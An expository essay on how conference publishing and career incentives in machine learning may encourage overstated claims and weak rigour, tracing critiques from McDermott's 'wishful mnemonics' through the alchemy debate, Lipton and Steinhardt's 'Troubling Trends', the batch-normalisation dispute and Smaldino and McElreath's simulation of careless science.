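# Publication pressure in machine learning and its effect on claims and rigour

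## How machine-learning papers are published and what they are worth to their authors

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, and universities, companies and funders judge them largely by the papers those conferences accept. Many people in the field think this system damages the work by tempting authors to claim more in an abstract than the experiments support, and to skip the slower experiments that would show why a method helps.

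A researcher's job, promotion and funding depend on how many papers they publish and where, an arrangement usually called "publish or perish". Garfield (1996) looked for the phrase's origin in *What Is The Primordial Reference For The Phrase 'Publish Or Perish'?*, and later searches of digitised books found earlier uses. *The "Publish or Perish" Phenomenon* (2025) dates the first printed use to 1928, when the sociologist Clarence Marsh Case suggested that American sociology was getting worse as it grew more plentiful. He partly blamed a promotion system that amounted to a warning to publish or perish. The geographer William Morris Davis reportedly used the same words in 1904 as friendly advice, meaning that unprinted knowledge dies, but the source is an obituary from thirty years later. The phrase took on its modern force at Harvard under James Bryant Conant, president from 1933 to 1953,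 when assistant professors who had not won promotion by the end of a fixed term had to leave.

### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, researchers present early results at conferences and publish finished papers in journals. Computer scientists often publish only at conferences. In *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road*, a history thesis on American computing, Bouma-Sims (2021) counted about 2.5 million conference papers among the 4.9 million entries in dblp, a large computer science bibliography. According to a German Research Foundation report cited in *Beyond Journals* (2026), conferences are more central to computer science than to any other discipline.

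The usual explanation for publishing at conferences rather than in journals is speed. In 1999 three senior computer scientists, David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, wrote the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, a memo for deans who were used to counting journal articles. They wrote that a conference paper reached print in seven months, compared with one to two years for a journal article, and received four or five reviews, compared with two or three at a journal. They conceded that conferences set tight page limits and left authors little time to polish.

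Speed cannot fully explain the preference for conferences, since genetics also grew fast and kept its journals. Bouma-Sims also doubts the theory that cheap word processing made printed proceedings easy to distribute in the 1980s, because none of the eight professors interviewed for the thesis mentioned it. Bouma-Sims instead favours path dependence, arguing that conferences already mattered when the field was small and full of industrial researchers who cared little for journal credit, and that the boom of the 1980s entrenched the habit. Eight interviews are limited evidence, but one is directly relevant to machine learning. An artificial-intelligence researcher recalled that a journal article was worth perhaps two conference papers at the start of the interviewee's career, and that the field moved towards conferences during the 1980s.

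Some computer scientists have criticised the reliance on conferences. In *Communications of the ACM* in 2009, the theorist Lance Fortnow complained that researchers submit when a deadline arrives and not when the work is ready, and that many do just enough to get in. Fortnow also pointed out that nearly half the winners of the Gödel Prize, an award for theory papers, had either failed to get into the top theory conferences on the first attempt or never appeared there. Halpern and Parkes (2011), in *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination*, similarly complained that page limits and deadlines leave little room for serious revision. Boaz Barak defended the conferences in *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, arguing in part that if researchers write X papers a year and reviewers have Y hours to give, the average paper gets Y/X hours, whatever the format.

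The three conferences that cover machine learning as a whole are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). AAAI, the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, also covers the rest of AI. Language researchers favour ACL, the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and computer vision researchers favour CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. Researchers also publish in journals. The best known of the newer ones, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), has no annual deadline, and the organisers of NeurIPS (2026) have included some of its papers in the conference programme.

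### One paper through one cycle

Researchers who finished a paper in the spring of 2026 could immediately post it on an archive such as arXiv as a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has checked. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows preprints but tells reviewers not to search for them, because reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names.

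The abstract was due at NeurIPS on 4 May and the paper on 6 May, with nine pages for the main text and a compulsory checklist on topics such as reproducibility. Usually three or four volunteers, most of them authors themselves, review each paper. They score its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall mark from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The authors received the reviews on 22 July. They could answer each one in up to 10,000 characters and report new results, but they could not upload a revised paper. The reviewers discussed the paper with the authors from 27 July to 3 August, then among themselves for another week. An area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews, then recommended a decision, and the authors heard on 24 September, twenty weeks after the paper deadline.

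Authors seldom abandon a paper after a rejection. They may not submit the same work to two conferences at once, but after one rejects it they can submit it to another. In its call for papers, ICLR set a deadline of 25 September, one day after the NeurIPS decisions, for anyone who had registered an abstract by 18 September. ICLR's decisions are due on 16 December. Linara Adilova, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in the Lamarr Institute's *Slow Science* that authors usually have about two months between major deadlines, and that they move papers from one conference to another in the hope of kinder reviewers.

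NeurIPS asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, and also whether the results matter. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* treats these as separate judgements, describing correctness as mostly objective, though verifying it can take a huge amount of work, and significance as entirely a matter of taste. A bold abstract may well make a paper seem more significant without making it more correct. The NeurIPS organisers push against overstatement by asking reviewers to reward authors who are frank about limitations, and by reminding area chairs that a new approach may not match the best existing results at first. But reviewers do not have to read the supplementary material, which often contains the awkward details.

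### What an acceptance buys

The best-documented reward is academic promotion. Swarthmore's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* describe conferences as the typical premier venue for computer science, and the department sends the college's tenure committee the Computing Research Association's current advice. That advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), places strong conferences level with journals or above them. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (Kim, 2018) also describes conference papers as a formal basis for hiring, promotion and tenure. Some countries also grade the conferences. *Beyond Journals* lists China's CCF ranking and Brazil's Qualis system.

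Fortnow, who has taken part in academic hiring, wrote that when academics judge a candidate, they look first at the quality and quantity of the conferences where the candidate's work has appeared. How many papers a candidate needs is much less certain. Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026), in *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, repeat the saying that a new PhD needs "10 good papers" to get a good academic interview, and add that companies now expect the same. They offer no hiring data for the figure, and their field is software engineering, not machine learning. They do report survey responses from 280 software-engineering researchers, of whom over 18% had put their names to more than 20 papers in three years and over 40% named reviewing or publishing as their greatest source of stress. Publication norms differ widely even within computing. Amato and colleagues note that students in some areas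 produce two or three papers in a whole doctorate, while students in others publish several a year.

Applicants commonly believe that the most sought-after machine-learning groups expect a published paper before the doctorate begins, but this belief rests on hearsay rather than admissions records. ICLR's organisers say that institutions use peer review to help allocate grant money, computing power, jobs and tenure, but they do not show how much weight a paper carries. ICLR's author guidelines for 2027 specify a smaller benefit, which is that one earlier acceptance at a recognised venue exempts an author from the one-paper limit on newcomers.

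*Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) describes how recruiters have long read strong publications as a sign that a candidate understands the field, which is hard to observe directly. This gives employers a reason to count papers, but candidates can respond by writing more papers of lower quality. Lockwood (2021), in *In Defense of the Paper*, estimates that machine-learning researchers have about five major conferences a year, and argues that a rational author with enough material for one good paper will split it into two weaker ones. Participants at a 2024 symposium, whose discussions appear in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), also said that publish or perish favours quantity over quality. These last two sources give opinions from people in the field, and neither measures how many authors behave this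 way.

The Computing Research Association has tried to reduce the role of paper counts in evaluating researchers. Wright (2015), in *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion*, announced a memo by Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider that urged departments to separate quality from quantity. Shaw and colleagues say the association proposed judging people on three to five papers. They conclude that this has not worked on its own, because university rankings and employers kept rewarding the number of papers.

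### A one-point gain

To illustrate the complaint, suppose a doctoral student designs a new layer for a neural network that identifies birds in photographs. The student tests it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. This benchmark has 1,000 photographs, and the score is the percentage that the network identifies correctly. The student also tests a baseline, an existing method used for comparison. The baseline scores 80% and the new method 81%. No earlier paper reports a higher score, so 81% is the state of the art (SOTA), the best result so far on that benchmark. In the abstract, the student claims that the method "significantly advances" the field. The evidence for this claim is the two scores.

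Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the network adjusts itself at each step. Tuning is the search for the settings under which a method does best. To get these results, the student tried forty combinations of settings for the new method but ran the baseline once, on its default settings. Trying forty combinations for the baseline might have raised its score by a point too.

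Luck could also account for the gap. Suppose the two methods disagree on 90 photographs, with the new one right on 50 and the baseline on 40. Ninety tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. The student also trained each network only once, and a second run from a different random starting point might have changed either score.

Finally, the new method combined the new layer with longer training. The student could have separated their effects with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to measure how much it contributes, but did not run one.

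| Statement | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| The new method scored 81% on this benchmark in one run | Yes |
| It scored one point more than the baseline on default settings | Yes |
| It is better than the baseline | Not shown: unequal tuning, one run each, a gap that chance could produce |
| The new layer caused the gain | Not shown: no ablation |
| It significantly advances the field | Not shown: one point on one set of bird photographs |

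The standard the student misses is an old one. In the Computing Research Association's 1999 memo, Patterson, Snyder and Ullman quote the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who observed that in a field that studies things people make, anyone can create something new, so researchers have to show that their creation is better. They add that tying the improvement to the idea matters as much as measuring its size. Lockwood argues that the push for state-of-the-art scores works against this, because authors credit a gain to a new theory when tuning or a lucky random start produced it. The student could have written an honest abstract that reported a one-point gain over an untuned baseline and said the cause was unknown, but the paper would have been harder to get accepted.

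### Overstatement and its neighbours

Overstatement means wording a claim more strongly or more broadly than the paper's own evidence supports. The claim need not be false, since the new layer may be a large advance even though the student has not shown it. Rigour is broader and covers designing, running and reporting research so that its conclusions follow from its evidence. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, divide it into six facets, including whether the methods suit the question and whether the findings support the inferences. The bird paper fails on both counts, but an abstract can also be inflated when the experiment was careful, or modest when it was sloppy.

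Error, fraud and irreproducibility are separate faults from overstatement and need different remedies. If the student's script had marked ten wrong answers as right, the 81% would be an error, and the abstract would be wrong even with every adjective removed. If the student had made up the score, it would be fraud, which involves intent to deceive. If another laboratory followed the paper and could not get near 81%, perhaps because the authors left out the learning rate, the result would be irreproducible, however the abstract was worded. The abstract could be overstated even if the student's numbers were correct, honest and reproducible by anyone with the code. Whether a re-run succeeds or fails therefore does not show whether an abstract was inflated.

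The complaint about publish or perish in machine learning combines three questions: how common overstatement is, whether it has grown, and whether pressure to publish causes it. Measuring how common it is requires comparing the wording of many papers with their evidence. To tell whether it has grown, researchers have to apply the same standard to old and new papers, since a field full of inflated abstracts today may always have been full of them. The question of cause is the hardest to settle. The conferences have grown enormously, but over the same years the field also gained commercial money, press attention, many inexperienced authors and, lately, AI writing tools, and any of these could change how people write. Attributing overstatement to publication pressure requires comparing researchers who face more of it with otherwise similar researchers who face less.

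## Warnings from inside the field, 1976 to 2018

AI researchers complained about weak scholarship long before they blamed publishing incentives for it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) argued that programmers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A researcher might call a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND", although the computer would run the same instructions under any other name. McDermott called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) quotes this suggestion at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

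McDermott also mocked researchers who wrote up programs they had never finished. In Ireson-Paine's summary, they list the shortcomings of version I and then behave as though they had already written version II, which discourages anyone else from writing it. McDermott blamed the habits of hackers and the need to explore weird ideas for crippling the field's self-discipline, and said researchers had to criticise one another before outsiders did it for them. This explanation does not involve promotion or paper counts. McDermott closed by expressing faith that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

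Mitchell applied the idea of wishful mnemonics to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the skill they hope to test. One example is the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a well-known set of language tasks. When programs beat the human score on tests like this, newspapers reported that computers had overtaken people at understanding language. But the tests covered only narrow versions of the skill, and a program could sometimes pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts.

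### Small gains on standard data sets

In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that AI researchers rarely published any evaluation of how well their systems performed. Machine-learning researchers later published evaluations routinely, and by the 2000s critics were objecting to the evaluations themselves.

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, examined classifiers in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006). These programs learn from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and those who will default. He argued that simple methods already achieve most of the possible accuracy, and that the small gains from complicated methods often disappear in practice.

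To support the argument about simple methods, Hand took ten data sets at random and compared three error rates on each. One came from a default rule that puts every case in the commonest class. Another came from linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight lines or flat surfaces. The last was the lowest error rate Hand could find in the literature. Four of the ten show the range of results:

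| Data set | Default rule | 1936 method | Best published method | Share of the possible gain achieved by the 1936 method | Errors of the 1936 method as a multiple of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Vehicles | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

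On all ten data sets, the 1936 method achieved at least 85% of the best published method's improvement over the default rule. On the image segments, it achieved 91%, improving on the default rule by 67.7 percentage points, compared with 74.6 for the best published method.

Hand then argued that the remaining gains are fragile, because researchers usually test a method on data resembling the data it learned from, while real conditions change over time. Using 92,258 two-year personal loans that a British bank made between 1993 and 1997, Hand trained a simple linear method and a more complicated decision tree on early customers and tested both on later ones. The tree did better at first, but its advantage had faded by about the 40,000th customer. A bank has to wait two years to learn whether its first borrowers repaid, so it could not have started using the tree until roughly the time the advantage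 disappeared.

Hand also pointed out that comparisons will tend to overstate a new method's advantage, even if nobody cheats, because inventors usually test their own methods and know how to get the best out of them. Sharing standard data sets makes comparison easier, but if enough researchers try enough methods on the same data set, some methods will score well by luck. This will happen more often as the data set becomes more popular.

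The Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman replied in the same journal with *Comment* (2006). He accepted nearly all of Hand's premises, and even recommended ignoring the winner of any published comparison and looking at how the other methods ranked, since the authors had less at stake in those. But he denied that progress was an illusion. On six of Hand's ten data sets, the 1936 method made at least 45% more errors than the best method. Friedman pointed out that if one program for reading postcodes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, however small both error rates are.

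Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that there had been substantial advances and restated the claim more mildly, saying that their practical impact had been inflated. Hand also suggested that the two of them had different applications in mind. Handwritten digits change little from year to year, so a small gain in reading them is likely to last, whereas borrowers and fraudsters change their behaviour. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, gave further evidence for simple rules. Holte also offered an exception to Hand's argument, which was a way to compare methods when nobody knows how common each class will be or how serious each kind of mistake will be.

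Friedman was closer to right about progress. Complicated methods later made very large gains, especially the deep neural networks that took over the field after 2012. Hand had allowed for this by guessing that the next big advance would come from more powerful computers and data storage. Friedman agreed with Hand that comparisons were biased, and later progress did not refute this. But neither attributed the bias to career pressure. Friedman wrote about fads and gurus, and Hand admitted that he enjoyed inventing a method that seemed slightly better than its rivals.

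### What reviewers would publish

In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory placed more of the blame on publishing. She complained that machine-learning researchers were improving scores without finding out whether the improvements mattered to anyone else. Many of them used the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive of data sets, which includes measurements of irises and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff observed that the long competition to classify these did not seem to have affected botany or mycology.

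Wagstaff counted papers, which most critics in this period did not do. Of 152 papers at the 2011 ICML conference, 148 included experiments. Fifty-five of those used UCI data, and 34 used only UCI or artificial data. Just one of the 148 interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from.

That kind of interpretation matters because the same score can mean different things for different tasks. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone planning to eat a mushroom might want 99% or more. Averaging accuracy over many data sets hides this difference. Testing for statistical significance does not solve the problem, since a gain that is probably not luck may still not be useful.

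Wagstaff's explanation was that reviewers neither asked for such interpretation nor rewarded it. A useful project involves finding a problem, collecting data, choosing and testing a method, and persuading people to use the result. The main conferences treated only the middle part as publishable, and their reviewers tended to take "machine learning contribution" to mean a new algorithm or new theory. To encourage the rest of the work, Wagstaff proposed six challenges, including saving $100 million through better decisions and saving a human life through a diagnosis or treatment that a machine-learning system recommended.

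The count shows how rarely authors connected their results to an outside subject, but it covers one conference in one year. It does not measure overstatement, since a paper can honestly report a modest gain on the iris data. Wagstaff did not test whether reviewers caused the neglect, and offers another explanation, that few machine-learning researchers knew enough botany or medicine to interpret the results. The problem was at least twenty years old by then. Wagstaff quotes Jaime Carbonell, the editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, who made much the same complaint about the UCI data in 1992.

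Nine years later, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) extended Wagstaff's complaint to newer tests. In one case, designers had chosen a set of language tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. The tasks therefore reflected what researchers in the field found interesting, which may not be what the benchmark's name suggests it measures.

### The alchemy dispute

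The argument became much more public in December 2017 at NIPS, as the NeurIPS conference was then called. In a speech accepting the conference's Test of Time award for a paper written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Rahimi acknowledged that alchemy had produced useful things, including advances in metallurgy, glass-making and medicines, but pointed out that alchemists had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi said alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but wanted something better for systems that affect health care and public debate.

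Rahimi gave examples of methods that worked without anyone knowing why. An engineer had written to say that a network stopped learning after another team changed how a software library rounded numbers. Rahimi also showed a very small network on which the standard training method seemed to get stuck, even though a different method could reduce the error much further. He asked for simple theorems and simple experiments to explain such behaviour, and urged researchers to put less effort into beating one another's scores.

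Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied on that site within days. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers have often built things before anyone understood them, such as the telescope and the steam engine, and theory followed once the inventions had proved useful. LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with tidier mathematics that worked less well, partly because nobody could prove that training neural networks would succeed.

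This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a method until a theorem explains it. It is less effective against Rahimi's request for simple experiments, because an ablation requires no theory. LeCun agreed that the field needed more understanding, so the two disagreed mainly about how urgently it was needed and whether its absence discredited current practice. Neither presented evidence on how often researchers skipped experiments that would have helped.

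Rahimi returned to the subject the next year with D. Sculley, Jasper Snoek and Alex Wiltschko in *Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor*, a short ICLR workshop paper. The title borrows a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Sculley and colleagues argued that standards of evidence had not kept up with the pace of results, and cited several re-runs in which careful tuning removed gains that earlier papers had reported. They tied this to peer review, where reviewers are more likely to accept a paper if its method beats the previous best, so authors work towards a win even when another experiment would teach them more.

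They proposed that authors of experimental papers should do five things:

- Tune every method in a comparison, including the baselines, and report how they did it.
- Break down the results by type of example, since a better average can hide worse performance on some of them.
- Run ablations on every change from the earlier method, separately and in some combinations.
- Check how the method behaves on unusual data from outside the normal test set.
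- Report at least one case in which the new method does not beat the old one.

These rules would have required the student with the bird photographs to tune the baseline and run an ablation. The requirement to report a failure goes furthest, because it would make a paper with only wins look suspicious. Sculley and colleagues proposed the rules for discussion and did not test whether they would improve published work.

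### Four patterns in published papers

A few months later, Zachary Lipton at Carnegie Mellon and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford published the most detailed criticism of the period, *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). The paper described four habits that they believed were spreading: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what produced a gain, using mathematics to impress readers, and misusing language. They wrote it for a debate workshop at ICML and said it was not a balanced view of the field. They took their examples mainly from their own papers and from researchers they admired, to avoid embarrassing junior authors who could not easily answer back.

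Lipton and Steinhardt's example of an unidentified source of gains concerned programs that predict the next word in a text. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom showed in 2018 that better tuning accounted for improvements that earlier authors had credited to new network designs. Lipton and Steinhardt argued that authors who change several things at once and skip the ablation seem to have done more work than they have, while readers wrongly conclude that every change is necessary. They suggested that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job. A reviewer may, for instance, prefer a paper that combines three ideas without testing each one to a paper that gets the same improvement from a single idea and reports that two others failed, even though the second team found out more.

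Lipton and Steinhardt took the word "mathiness" from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without connecting them tightly. Their example was the 2015 paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. The paper included a theorem that Adam would converge on a simple class of problems called convex, but training neural networks, the paper's main subject, is not a convex problem. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam still worked well in practice, so the theorem had contributed little beyond an appearance of depth. Lipton knew from experience why researchers include such theorems. When he was a doctoral student, a colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague did not approve of the practice but knew how reviewers behaved.

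Lipton and Steinhardt criticised a 2017 paper, as an example of misused language, for reporting "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". The program did well on test images drawn from the same source as the images it had learned from. Dermatologists do a different task, because they deal with a much wider range of cases and conditions, so the phrase would claim too much even if the score were correct. The criticism is close to McDermott's complaint about a loop named "UNDERSTAND". Lipton admitted that he had himself named a technique "fear".

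They also objected to reusing technical terms for different things. "Deconvolution", for example, meant reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but came to mean a different operation. Other words have several meanings. "Generalisation" can mean doing well on new examples from the same source or doing well in a quite different setting, and a reader who confuses the two will overestimate what a program can do.

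### Batch normalisation and internal covariate shift

Lipton and Steinhardt used the batch normalization paper, one of the most influential in deep learning, as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Rahimi had used the same example in his alchemy talk, asking whether anyone would like to see a definition of "internal covariate shift", the phenomenon that supposedly explained why the method worked.

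A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. During training it processes a small batch of examples at a time, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the error. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, of Google, introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers on their way through the network. For each unit in a layer, it takes the values x that the unit produces across the batch and computes

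x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ is the mean of those values, σ² is their variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples, the mean is 5 and the variance is also 5, so the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies each result by one number and adds another. It learns both numbers during training, which lets it choose a different scale if that works better.

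Ioffe and Szegedy used batch normalization to match the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Many researchers soon adopted the method, and its usefulness is not in dispute.

In 2015, Ioffe and Szegedy said that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. As Lipton and Steinhardt pointed out, their paper never specified how to measure this change, so readers could not tell exactly what the claim meant. The name added to the confusion, because statisticians already used "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and answers the same. Other researchers repeated the explanation as fact. Hyeonwoo Noh, Seunghoon Hong and Bohyung Han, for example, wrote in the same year that it was "well known" that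 internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry of MIT tested the explanation that batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. If it does, making the inputs unstable again should remove the benefit. They added random noise after the normalisation and changed the noise's mean and variance at every training step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained faster than that network and almost as fast as one with normal batch normalisation.

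Santurkar and colleagues also proposed measuring the shift by comparing a layer's gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust its weights, before and after updating the layers that precede it. A large difference means that those updates have disrupted the later layer. By this measure, batch normalisation often failed to reduce the shift and sometimes increased it.

Their own explanation was that batch normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so a gradient stays reliable over a longer step. Johan Bjorck and colleagues, in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018), attributed most of the method's benefit to the larger training steps it allows. These accounts are compatible, though neither is necessarily complete.

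The noise experiment is strong evidence against the original explanation in its most natural form. It cannot rule out every version, because Ioffe and Szegedy had not said which measure of shift they meant, and a defender could always propose another. This vagueness made the claim hard to check in 2015 and hard to refute in 2018. An author can avoid the problem fairly easily by labelling a guess as a guess. Lipton and Steinhardt praised the 2014 paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, for doing this. The paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, but keeps the comparison in a section marked "Motivation".

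### Suspected causes

Lipton and Steinhardt followed their own advice and said they were speculating about whether the four habits were becoming more common, and why.

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt suspected that rapid progress had made people complacent. Authors with strong results may feel free to add an unsupported story about why their method works, and reviewers may feel obliged to accept the paper anyway. Rejecting it might achieve little, since the authors can submit it unchanged to another conference, where reviewers may miss the flaws.

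They also blamed the growth of the field since about 2012, which left more papers for each reviewer and fewer experienced people among the reviewers. New reviewers may be easier to impress with a complicated design or an irrelevant theorem, while experienced reviewers with too much to read may fall back on a checklist and favour papers that fit a formula.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" also pointed to rewards from outside science. Journalists like descriptions that make programs sound human, and investors have sometimes funded a company on the strength of a single paper. Lipton had found that press coverage attracted some investors, which gave authors a financial reason to seek it. Investors became interested in chatbots at about the same time as researchers began describing chatbots in human terms, and the paper acknowledged that either development could have encouraged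 the other.

Lipton and Steinhardt say little about the pressure to publish. They mention bibliometrics, meaning counts of papers and citations, among the short-term measures of success that may distort scholarship, but they say much more about reviewers, journalists and investors. An author may inflate an abstract because they need three papers for a job or because they want to start a company, and these motives would need different remedies.

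All the critics from McDermott onwards relied on examples. Hand, who used ten data sets, and Wagstaff, who reviewed a single year of conference papers, came closest to measurement, but neither measured how many papers claim more than their evidence supports. None of the critics tested whether the faults had increased or whether pressure to publish caused them. Their examples do show that the faults occurred in prominent and influential papers.

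### "You can't argue with success"

Lipton and Steinhardt expected readers to object that machine learning was doing extremely well, so its culture could hardly be so bad. Some people who read their drafts made the objection more specific by comparing research to the way neural networks learn. A small random batch of data gives only a noisy estimate of how to adjust the network, but training on such batches usually reaches a good answer faster than calculating the exact adjustment each time. These readers suggested that a field that publishes many rough papers might likewise advance faster than one that publishes fewer careful ones.

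The objectors had a good example in the 2012 paper that began the boom in deep learning, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. It combined several techniques without ablations, and some later proved unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that the ablations might not have been worth waiting for. They also took seriously the risks that high standards would keep out strange new ideas and that papers would take years to appear, as they often do in economics. Perhaps, too, some people should invent methods and others should work out why they succeed.

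Their main answer to the objection was that the loose habits were a result of the field's success, not a cause of it, and came later, as the field attracted crowds and money. Several of the papers that made deep learning possible were careful experimental studies, for example of how to search for good settings and which mathematical functions work best inside a network. The critics also argued that the habits were already doing harm. Researchers had cited unsupported claims thousands of times, and the European Parliament had passed a report that considered rules for robots that "become or are made self-aware". They thought human-sounding language in scientific papers was partly to blame for the report.

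The answer shows that careful work contributed to the boom, but not that the field would have advanced as fast if everyone had worked that way. Lipton and Steinhardt's more modest argument is easier to accept. They estimated that in many cases their standards would require only a few extra days of experiments and some more careful writing. They gave no figures for the extra work, which must vary greatly between a small experiment and a network that takes weeks to train, but labelling a speculation as one takes no computing time. They also said that authors should break the rules if they could not otherwise share a good idea. They agreed with readers who thought the field would correct itself, and added that it does so through this kind of argument.

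## Models and evidence on publication pressure from science at large

Paper counts were only a small part of Lipton and Steinhardt's list of suspected causes, but researchers who study science as a whole had already examined them much more closely. Some built simulations to test whether rewarding publications could lower research quality even if every scientist was honest. Others looked for the effect in real data, mostly from biology and medicine, with conflicting results.

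### How careless methods could spread without cheating

The best-known of these simulations, from Smaldino and McElreath's *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), treats research habits as traits that spread by natural selection. Laboratories have different habits, some habits produce more papers than others, and students keep their supervisors' habits when they start their own laboratories. If universities hire the people with the most papers, the habits that produce papers fastest will become more common, even if nobody adopts them in order to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over the generations because long-necked giraffes got more food and had more offspring, without any giraffe having to stretch.

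The simulation contains 100 laboratories. A laboratory's power, W, is the probability that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents everything it does to avoid fooling itself. Effort reduces the false-positive rate, α, which is the probability of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Effort also takes time. In each period, a laboratory starts a new investigation with probability

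h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e)

Smaldino and McElreath assume that one new hypothesis in ten is true, and that journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

Take a careful laboratory with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. Its false-positive rate is 0.8/16, or 5%, and it starts an investigation in about 62.5% of periods. The chance that an investigation gives a positive result is 0.1 × 0.8 for the true hypotheses plus 0.9 × 0.05 for the false ones, which comes to 0.125. The laboratory therefore publishes about 0.08 results per period, and 64% of them are true. At the minimum effort of 1, a laboratory starts an investigation in every period and has a false-positive rate of 67%. It publishes 0.68 results per period, and only 12% of them are true. Over 100 periods, the averages are as follows:

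| Effort | False-positive rate | Investigations | Published results | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62.5 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 15 | 20% | 76.5 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 8 | 60 | 12% |

The most careless laboratory makes more true discoveries than the careful one, 8 compared with 5, but it also publishes 60 false ones, and readers cannot tell them apart.

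The careless laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many results as the careful one. Working faster accounts for a factor of only 1.6. The rest comes from journals rejecting negative results, which the careless laboratory seldom gets.

At the end of each period, the program draws ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest, then draws ten again and copies the one with the most credit from its publications. The new laboratory inherits its parent's level of effort, occasionally with a small random change. Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory at an effort of 75, held power at 0.8 and ran the program for a million periods. Effort fell and false discoveries rose, although no laboratory cheated or changed its methods during its lifetime.

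### Whether replication prevents the decline

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication by other scientists, which could expose careless work, slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it. Effort still fell to its minimum even when half of all investigations were replications. The model's terms strongly favoured replication. Every replication was publishable and earned half as much credit as a new result, and a laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing it.

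To find out why, they ran a simpler version with only careful and careless laboratories. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but a few careless ones escaped exposure by luck and scored highest of all. The full simulation copies the top scorers, so these few were enough to spread careless methods.

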